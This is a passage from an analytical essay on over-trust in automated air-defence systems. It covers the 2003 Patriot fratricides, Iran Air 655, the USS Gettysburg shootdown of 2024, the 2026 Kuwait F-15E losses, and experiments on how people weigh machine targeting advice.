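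To cut the share of engagements that were false alarms from 18 percent to 1 percent against nine missiles, engineers would have had to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 450,000 sorties, a 22-fold improvement. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the share would have fallen to about 0.2 percent with no change in the false-alarm rate. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that the largely automatic way of operating, and the trust that went with it, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to the war of 2003.

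The figure of one in 20,500, like the 18 percent, leaves out every aircraft that the computer misclassified but no crew shot at. The wingman's F/A-18 was one of these, so the computer misclassified aircraft more often than crews shot them down, perhaps much more often. Nobody has published a total for these misclassifications.

Counting sorties also leaves out how many times radars could detect each aircraft. About 60 American and allied batteries were deployed, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every battery had detected every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million detections, or one mistaken shot per 1.2 million detections.

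A third limit works in the other direction, because the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to engage after the F/A-18 loss on 2 April, and later sorties ran little risk. If coalition aircraft flew at an even rate through the 30 days, they had flown about 19,000 sorties by 2 April, and the loss rate while the Patriots were free to fire was about one in 9,600. Many of those aircraft never came within range of a Patriot, so the rate for those that did would be higher still.

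| What one counts | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| American engagements | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Sorties before the Air Force withdrew authority (estimate) | about 19,000 | 1 in 9,600 |
| All coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sightings, if each of 60 batteries saw each sortie once | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

### Over-trust and the rival explanations

By these numbers, the crews over-trusted the Patriot, relying on its labels more than the labels' reliability in that war justified. It is harder to say whether this caused the shootdowns, because a crew with well-calibrated trust might also have fired, and other faults were involved.

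Central Command preferred to explain the Tornado shootdown as a failure of IFF. The Defense Science Board listed IFF as the first of three shortfalls, followed by poor awareness of the surrounding airspace and the Patriot's operating philosophy. The Board wrote that the encrypted Mode 4 "performed very poorly", and it was "puzzled" that a weakness seen in many training exercises had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

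Unreliable IFF does not rule out over-trust, though. If friendly aircraft often failed to reply in exercises, a crew that knew this had good reason to doubt a missile label based partly on a missing reply. IFF also explains little about the F/A-18 if investigators were right to blame radar interference, because the interference would have produced a false target with no transponder to reply.

Isolation could also help explain the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot batteries, airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably exchange tracks or match one another's, so a battery could be "very much alone". Isolation does not explain the F/A-18 shootdown, because the two batteries and the command post were in contact and still accepted a false track.

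Ding blames an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, contractors design and build to them, and users try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive. He traces the Patriot's problems to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernize the system's software. Hawley told him in an interview that an early control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already spent the money.

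Ding's most telling example is from the Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because its computer's timing drifted when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. Ding thinks earlier contact with users would also have shown designers, before 2003, that the criteria for identifying missiles needed adjusting to the enemy at hand. This fits the RAF Board's complaint that the criteria were far too broad.

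His case is weaker as an explanation of why crews fired. By his own standard, strong evidence would be a known fault that came from software development and that more training could not have addressed. Patriot was known to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the RAF Board listed training among the causes of that fault too. His positive example, scheduling software that the Air Force improved within hours during the 2021 Kabul airlift, did not have to tell friend from enemy. He also uses the count of 12 engagements that includes the F-16, and he says the Defense Science Board blamed IFF technology built by Raytheon, although the Board's public summary does not say who built it.

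The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" is more fatalistic. He argued that when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and each step follows quickly on the last, some combination of small failures will eventually cause a disaster that nobody foresaw. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well, since it required a false track, launchers on standby, batteries in automatic mode and an officer who said "ready" without meaning "fire". Hawley himself wrote in 2017 that shootdowns like those of 2003 must count as normal accidents.

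That is hard to reconcile with his earlier causal chain, which is made up of decisions that people could have made differently. Ding accepts Perrow's account for the false track but not for the Tornado. Even this may concede too much, because Echo Battery's soldiers had been seeing false tracks for weeks before White died. But nobody foresaw that an order to get ready would launch a missile.

Over-trust better explains the Tornado shootdown than the F/A-18 one. Because the Patriot crew trusted the system too much, they did not catch the error caused by a bad criterion and a dead transponder before they launched. By the time of the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders no longer trusted the system to fire unchecked, but a misunderstanding about its mode defeated their precaution.

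### What a skeptical crew could have done in a minute

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal less than one, with the crew watching up to 50 tracks. Hawley gives under 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, gives three minutes from the missile classification to the Tornado's destruction. These may be different intervals, since three minutes would include the interceptor's flight. The Ministry's one minute is the best figure for the decision itself, because the RAF Board had the witnesses' statements.

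The crew had a minute, which was enough time to check the track's speed. If operators could call it up, as Riggs's sources said, they could have seen within seconds that the Tornado was flying at less than half the speed Postol gives for a HARM. But the computer also had the speed, and its criteria were evidently broad enough to include missiles no faster than a Tornado. To overrule it, the crew would have needed to know which missiles Iraq owned and how fast they flew, but its training had covered generic threats.

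The crew could also have waited, and the RAF Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had. But waiting looked very dangerous. According to FlightGlobal, the crew destroyed the Tornado at a range of 25 kilometers, and a real HARM at that distance would have been about 40 seconds from the radar.

A rough calculation shows how much doubt it would have taken to hold fire. Suppose a real missile would have killed ten soldiers, while a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. If *p* is the chance that the missile is real, firing saves lives on average whenever

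$$10p > 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, } p > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

With no time for a further check, a crew that thought the label had only an even chance of being right should still have fired, so mild skepticism would not have changed the decision. The crew needed to know that a hostile anti-radiation missile was very unlikely in that war, which intelligence officers and trainers should establish before a battery deploys.

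Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because IFF problems left them so little time and information to override the computer. The argument is persuasive for operators who start doubting when the symbol appears, but less so for those who already know the system's typical errors and which display exposes them. Alpha Battery's officers did catch the mislabeled wingman, though they had more time than Echo's crew.

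If Hawley is right that the tactical director in White's case was not trying to fire, doubt about the track would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown. The director needed to know that the batteries would fire by themselves.

### What changed after 2003

The Army addressed this last fault most directly. After the war, some units routinely kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a replacement called Weapon Safe, a setting that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It prevents automatic launches without the drawback of standby. Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated engagement.

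In 2003, small crews in the battery and battalion control vans decided when to fire. The Army came to accept that two people in a van were no longer enough, and it also experimented with moving the decision to a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. The center, similar to the combat information center of a Navy ship, would have a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley cautioned that it first had to prove it could decide accurately and quickly enough.

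The Defense Science Board asked for a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software, displays and training that gave operators more control. It also wanted crews to practice on confusing scenarios that included surprises. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the head of the RAF's Strike Command had recommended having every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after takeoff, and modifying the Tornado so that any kind of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

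Hawley thought the most important change in training was that the Army now accepted that the system is not always right. Trainees worked through incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classification. But the courses became only slightly longer. His team also ran a demonstration in which expert soldiers coached an operational unit through deliberately difficult cases, with good results. According to Armed Forces Journal, units could get the extra training equipment afterward, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. Soldiers still moved to new posts before they became proficient, and it takes several years to reach even a journeyman's level.

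In 2006 tests of the next software version, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were "still all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side. The soldiers taking part were badly prepared, so the poor results do not show how well the software could work. The Army nevertheless sought permission to release the version, and Hawley says the request mostly ignored these problems.

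DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, found that the new version raised some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army also had only one simulator for the test, and DOT&E judged that a whole battalion could not be robustly evaluated without a second. The error that killed White had involved two batteries and a battalion command post. The Army planned to add realistic numbers of friendly aircraft to the tests in 2008, when it expected to have two simulators. The first test with two linked simulators ran from November 2009 to July 2010.

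By then, DOT&E concluded, the Patriot's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". The office was still asking the Army to upgrade the simulators to model IFF, to test the Patriot in exercises with other services and allies, and to fly it against a target that imitates an anti-radiation missile. After a September 2014 test of a new interceptor, DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements and that there was no money to improve it. Management had accepted the risk this posed to the coming operational test.

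That test ended in November 2017. The Patriot hit all five of its flight-test targets, but DOT&E found the training inadequate, as it had in three earlier rounds. The five hits gave some evidence of the hit rate but could not measure false alarms, because all five objects were targets. The office repeated its requests for an anti-radiation missile target and for exercises with many kinds of aircraft. It also wanted flight tests in which crews did not know when a target would come. So 14 years after the Tornado was shot down, the Army had still not carried out tests that combined the crowded sky and the type of threat involved in its loss.

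The Patriot version tested in 2017 included a newer IFF mode, better identification and measures against false tracks. A year later DOT&E judged it at least as effective as the previous version, but noted new problems in how operators and the system worked together. The detailed results are classified, so the public cannot tell whether the Patriot now misidentifies aircraft as missiles less often.

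### The cost of holding fire

Withdrawing the Patriots' authority to engage was the quickest remedy but also the riskiest. Until then they had engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they defended, and according to the Defense Science Board none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. After 2 April a battery needed specific permission from the Air Force for each shot. Bertuccelli estimates that when an Iraqi missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, one and a half to three minutes remained after the crew's own preparations. The interceptor's flight also had to fit into that time. Hawley writes that requesting permission is often impractical and that the order in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the Patriots to engage. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote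 in 2017.

Weapon Safe is a less burdensome restriction because the Patriot's own operators still make the decision. A crew can consent to each shot when nine missiles arrive in 30 days, but the same requirement could overwhelm it when dozens arrive together. Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little in such an attack are also a danger. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which is the hardest case because trusting the automation too much and trusting it too little are then both dangerous.

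An operator's consent protects friendly aircraft only if the operator has some reason to refuse it. American policy has long required "positive human control" of weapons like the Patriot without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

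## Mistaken shootdowns with other causes: Iran Air 655, USS Gettysburg and Kuwait

The U.S. Navy's counterpart to the Patriot is Aegis, the combined radar, computer and missile system on its cruisers and destroyers. Aegis can also fire by itself, but the Navy has relied more on human judgment than the Army did with the Patriot. Even so, Aegis cruisers mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. Over-trust in automation explains the Tornado shootdown fairly well, but it explains the Navy's two cases less well.

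### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655, a passenger airliner, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the strain on the crew. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

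The official American investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. As Ding recounts in *Machine Failing*, the system recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the *Vincennes* crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, the crew believed a system that was wrong.

One explanation concerns the display. Aegis gave controllers an aircraft's altitude but had no indicator to show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, a controller had to note an altitude $h_1$ at time $t_1$ and another, $h_2$, at time $t_2$, and then work out

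$$\text{rate of climb} = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

in the head, on a scratch pad or on a calculator, in the middle of a fight. It was also possible to read the wrong figure. When an airliner climbs toward a ship, its altitude rises while its distance falls, so anyone who took the distances for altitudes would report a descent.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for a rate-of-change indicator. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and few others on the software project had that kind of experience. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about the indicator. The Navy's part in such decisions was to read a requirements document and then attend a single meeting of a few hours.

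In Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction, the confusion came from track numbers instead. Ships that operate together share tracks, and *Vincennes* had numbered the airliner 4474 while a nearby American ship, USS *Sides*, had entered it as 4131. On this account, the Aegis computer merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone, then gave the number 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew of *Vincennes* asked for an update on 4474, they got accurate data on the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Some writers call this a freak occurrence, but Ding argues that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing a track's number automatically, and that Aegis should at least have warned operators when it did so.

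The Navy and Congress favored a psychological explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which a highly trained team expects a certain event, here an Iranian air attack, and unconsciously ignores or misreads information that does not fit. Later researchers argued that too much information and awkward displays explain the errors better than a shared bias.

Both technical accounts predict that several people would make the same mistake, and that it would make the aircraft seem more dangerous. Anyone who confused distance with altitude for an approaching aircraft would see a descent, and so would anyone who looked up the reassigned number. The shared mistake therefore does not favor the psychological explanation. But neither technical account explains why the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14 in the first place, and expectation might. Expectation might also explain why nobody checked.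 Most likely, the display or the numbering produced the wrong report and the crew's fear of an attack made it easy to believe, though the evidence does not rule out a simple misreading under stress.

Writers who use the case to make a point about trust in machines disagree about whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little. The Stanley Center, an American policy organization, blames Aegis for misidentifying the airliner as a fighter and the crew for trusting it too much to challenge it. Kahn and colleagues see a bias against the automation, since Aegis was right about the aircraft and the crew did not act on that. The Fogarty finding on altitude counts against the Stanley Center's version, and Ding attributes the F-14 identification to the ship's radar operators. But "bias against" is also too strong, because a crew has to notice a reading before it can distrust it, and Kahn and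 colleagues write only that the crew did not seem to recognize the information.

More trust in the machine would therefore have helped only if the crew had seen the right altitude and dismissed it. If someone misread distance as altitude, they already trusted the figure they thought they were reading. If the track-number account is correct, the crew believed what the computer displayed, and slightly less trust, enough to check the number against the symbol on the screen, would have helped. On the whole, a climb indicator and an alert for changed track numbers would have done more for *Vincennes* than any change in how much the crew trusted the system.

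Realistic tests could have exposed these weaknesses. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a critical report on how the Navy had tested Aegis. The auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight did not influence the answers. Threats in the tests came only from a predictable area, and crews knew a test was about to start when aircraft left it. They could also work out roughly when a threat would come and what type it would be. Like the Patriot's flight tests of 2017, these tests could not show how often a crew would misread an ambiguous aircraft.

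### How the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis

Kahn and colleagues set the two services side by side because their machines can do much the same things.

| Function | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | Operator labels a track friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| Automatic identification | One mode that assigns the label | Three settings, usable separately or together: query IFF within a chosen area, assign the label, remove false tracks such as weather |
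| Machine finds the threat, person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Machine fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special", for threats that meet set criteria |

The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and drills taught crews to accept it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that their IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army institutionalized a preference for automated decisions and the Navy a preference for human ones, and that both still had disasters.

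This is good evidence that an organization can choose how much to rely on a machine, because the hardware allowed either choice. The comparison is poor evidence about which choice is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents in two different wars, with no count of how many aircraft each service correctly left alone. The 1991 manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the accident, and it can't show what that crew had been taught.

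The manual also tells sailors who get no IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact if they can. If time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Navy's doubts about the equipment therefore mattered only when there was time to check the contact.

The manual's rule is defensible over an ocean where only military aircraft fly, but dangerous under an air route. Suppose a missile that reached the ship would kill 30 sailors, and a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a friendly jet. By the reckoning applied earlier to the Tornado, firing saves lives on average if the chance that the track is a missile is above one in 16, so a captain could be 90 percent sure that the contact was friendly and still be right to fire. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. The rule also relies on a working IFF,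 because a ship that knows its IFF is faulty has far more reason to suspect that the silent aircraft is one of its own.

### What USS Gettysburg's screens showed

A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser shot down a friendly aircraft. USS *Gettysburg* was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at American ships. At 23:25 universal time on 21 December 2024 (early on 22 December locally), *Gettysburg* launched an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the carrier. Within about a minute it launched another at a second Super Hornet. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the loss "all the more puzzling" because the ship had one of the most modern versions of Aegis, with far better networking and sensors than *Vincennes* had.

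The Navy published its investigation a year later, with large parts blacked out. The longest extracts are in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest timeline. The modern network was the weak point. According to the Indian air power institute CAPSS (2026), the ship deployed with known problems in three of the systems meant to identify friendly forces. The ship also commanded air defense for the whole group.

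| System | What it contributes | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Marks aircraft that reply correctly as friends | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and missing replies in Mode 5, the newest encrypted mode |
| Link 16 | Radio network on which friendly aircraft report their own identity and position | Degraded for weeks; down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Pools the radar data of several ships and aircraft | A known problem; IFF replies did not match up with its tracks |
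| The ship's SPY-1 radar | Searches for aircraft and missiles | Coverage reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
| E-2D Hawkeye | Radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its radar |

The sailors in the combat information center, the room from which a warship fights, had just changed shifts, and the new watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strikes that the carrier's aircraft had just flown against the Houthis. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return or by what route. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the cruiser, told investigators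 that the reassignment surprised him.

So when the jets approached, the computer showed them as "unknown", and it was the watch team that concluded they were anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing. People aboard the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

Investigators attributed the mistake in part to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The effect of that belief can be put in numbers. Let *m* be the share of friendly aircraft that the system fails to mark as friends, and assume that a missile never gets such a mark. Then, for a track with no mark,

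$$\frac{P(\text{missile})}{P(\text{friend})}\ \text{after the query} = \frac{1}{m}\times\frac{P(\text{missile})}{P(\text{friend})}\ \text{before it}$$

If there are ten friendly aircraft in the sky for every missile and the IFF misses one friend in 50, an unmarked track is five times as likely to be a missile as a friend. If the IFF misses half of them, the track is five times as likely to be a friend. These figures are invented, but they show how the same word on the same screen can mean opposite things depending on the state of the IFF, which nobody on watch had been warned about. The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse, because it ruled out the possibility that the unmarked track was a friend.

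The *Gettysburg* crew over-trusted their computer by assuming it would have identified the aircraft as friendly if they were. This differed from the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew trusted the information their computer displayed.

### Warnings that did not reach the captain

Some of the equipment seems to have recognized the jet. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, based his account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* on unnamed sources, before the Navy published its findings. He wrote that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the aircraft. In his account, the ship then cut back its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead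 of speaking up, but the report got stuck in the software.

According to Eyer, the ship's Aegis program tended to delay three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, electronic warfare reports, and the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16. The Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew. He explains that Aegis automatically queries a target before any missile launch and will not fire at one that returns a valid Mode 5 reply, so a lost reply also disabled the last safeguard. His view that these faults made the shootdown inevitable is hard to accept, because he also writes that the crew might have averted it by following its own procedures.

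Parts of his account have official support. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the problem between Aegis and IFF affected ships "across the board" and that the Navy had begun fixing the software. Another put the cost of correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident at more than $55 million. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the watch that the aircraft were friendly. Eyer is the only source for the valid reply and the stuck report.

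Eyer reports that a woman on the carrier also knew the jet was friendly and announced it over the air defense radio circuit, but did not press the point hard enough to be heard. By 23:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, on something the group had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* had meanwhile targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

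### How the second jet escaped

The two crew members of the first Super Hornet watched the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. The missile then turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers picked them up. The crew of the second jet, which had refueled from the first shortly before, saw the first jet explode. They then saw another missile leave the cruiser and correct its course toward them.

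The pilot lit the afterburners and began evasive maneuvers. According to an earlier account from the aircrew, in The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), the jet also dived to gain speed, and its countermeasures were not ready because the crew had already made the aircraft safe for landing. The pilot thought they should eject but told the weapons officer to wait one more second. They then saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind them, shaking the aircraft, and hit the sea.

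It is unclear why the missile missed. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated" before impact, but the crew's account does not mention this. In the 2024 account, the carrier's captain ordered all ships to abort any missiles in flight, but only after hearing of a shootdown that had already happened. A simpler explanation, which fits the crew's testimony, is that the missile had no thrust and could not keep up with a jet accelerating out of its path. If so, the pilot's quick reaction and some luck saved the aircraft, and the cruiser's crew played no part.

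### Too much trust in some machines, too little in others

Investigators blamed Hodges most, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose also reports that people at several levels could have prevented it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) notes that investigators faulted others up and down the chain of command for failing to voice concerns and for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

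The Navy's narrower public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" from the captain's subordinates, and of cohesion in the group. There is a good case for each. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two. But the summary does not mention IFF or Link 16, although the ship's means of recognizing friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks.

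Less trust would have helped on *Gettysburg* if the distrust had been specific to the IFF. A watch that knew its IFF was unreliable would have had reason to question an "unknown" label and ask the carrier by voice whether any aircraft were still out. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, made a similar point about himself, writing that an accurate assessment of the risks "would have inspired a questioning attitude". General distrust of the ship's computers would not have helped, because if Eyer is right they also held the valid reply and the emissions report that could have saved the jet. The crew needed what Lee and See call specific trust, doubting a missing IFF mark but believing a positive one. That required a current list of what was broken.

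Keeping people in charge of the decision did not prevent the error. The Navy has several sailors identify a track, but here their opinions were not independent because they shared the same screens and the same mistaken idea of who was still flying. The pace of the attack also contributed, although the ship's worst problems, the undisclosed faults and the missed planning, began hours or weeks before the Houthi response.

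### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is known about the three American F-15E strike fighters lost over Kuwait just after the Iran war began on 28 February 2026. All six crew members ejected safely. On 2 March, US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had "mistakenly shot down" the jets the day before, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Other accounts date the loss to 2 March, perhaps because of the time difference.

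At first this looked like a possible repeat of 2003, because "air defenses" suggests a missile battery on the ground and Kuwait operates Patriot. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* (Ryan) summarizes later accounts in the Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine, both from unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. The Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command declined to comment. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still described the single-fighter account as uncorroborated after an Iranian television broadcast of 17 June.

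In that broadcast, three men with their faces hidden said they had flown two Iranian F-5 jets to Kuwait at under 50 feet and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base. They claimed the confusion led a Kuwaiti pilot to shoot down the F-15Es. Iranian state television had good reason to air such a story, and nobody has confirmed the link to the shootdown. If true, the story would make the mistake easier to understand. A drone is slow and looks nothing like an F-15E, but a pilot who had just heard that enemy jets were overhead might well mistake the next fast jet for one of them.

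New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* presents the loss as a warning about AI. It raises the useful question of whether all three F-15Es failed to answer an IFF query or whether the people or software receiving the replies failed to recognize them. Until that is known, the title overstates the evidence. If a pilot fired, no public account suggests that a computer chose the targets or recommended the shots.

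Whether the pilot trusted the equipment too much or too little depends on the same missing fact. If the pilot ignored the F-15Es' IFF replies or never sent a query, more reliance on IFF would have saved the aircraft. If the replies failed to register, the pilot, like *Gettysburg*'s crew, needed to put less trust in the lack of an IFF reply. If ground controllers had already declared the aircraft hostile, the pilot's trust in the equipment may not have mattered. One pilot with one false belief could have caused all three losses, so they are weak evidence of three separate errors.

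On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected safely near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). An anonymous official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), but a full investigation was still under way.

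## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about targets

Accident investigators can rarely establish what a crew would have done without its machine. Experimenters can, by withholding the advice from some people or recording each person's answer before showing the advice. They also know when the advice is wrong because they plant the errors themselves. They can therefore test for over-trust by checking whether people make more mistakes after wrong advice than they make alone. Few experiments on targeting test this clearly, and the results conflict.

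### Choosing a missile with and without a recommendation

When the U.S. Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, it expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If an enemy air defense launcher suddenly appeared, someone would have to decide quickly which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend one.

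The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. Each student solved two problems on paper, using a printed table that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each. In one problem, shaded circles also ranked the missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The student circled a missile while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because the problem included a piece of intelligence that it could not take into account.

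Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendation was right. Overall, the recommendations made no significant difference to how often students chose correctly (p = 0.222), but students given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024).

This is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks. The students with wrong recommendations also had an extra fact to weigh, which may have made their problem harder with or without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain also used a significance test meant for pairs of answers from the same people, whereas right and wrong recommendations apparently went to different students. They accept that their results do not establish cause and effect. They also cite a cleaner comparison, a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft,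 in which pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse.

The shaded circles worked much like a confidence score, with the same limitation. They showed how well a missile fitted the factors in the algorithm, so the blackest circle could mark the wrong missile when something outside the algorithm mattered. Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype, in which the computer would find every missile that could reach the target and the operator would choose among them unaided.

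### Giving up a correct answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger effects with random advice. Civilian volunteers saw eight grey images in a row, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, each in half of the trials. The volunteer could then change the answer, and finally chose whether to fire a missile.

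Each volunteer did 12 trials and never learned whether any answer was right. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers reminded the volunteers that mistakes could kill children. The volunteers had no time limit for their answers.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423 |
| Correct at the first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
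| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, almost none of the volunteers changed an answer. But across all trials, including those where it disagreed, its advice raised the share of wrong identifications from about 28 to 37 percent in the laboratory and from 35 to 47 percent online.

Whether they reasoned badly is another matter. Suppose a volunteer thinks the first answer has a chance *c* of being right, and that the robot, judging independently, is right with probability *q*. If the robot disagrees, the odds that the volunteer was right are

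$$\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

These odds fall below even when *q* exceeds *c*, so the volunteer should switch to the robot's answer if the robot seems more reliable than their own memory. In the laboratory, volunteers' average confidence in their first answer was about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. It was 66 among those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed and 49 among those who switched. The online volunteers rated the robot's skill at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Given those beliefs, it made sense to switch, but volunteers were wrong to think the robot was good at the task.

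The volunteers had little chance to correct that belief. If a volunteer is right with probability *a*, the two will agree at a rate of

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

When a person's own accuracy, *a*, is 72 percent, a robot that guesses agrees with the person in six trials out of 12, and a robot that is right nine times in ten agrees in about eight. Few people would notice the difference without being told the correct answers. An operator who never learns what a missile hit has much the same difficulty judging a machine's advice.

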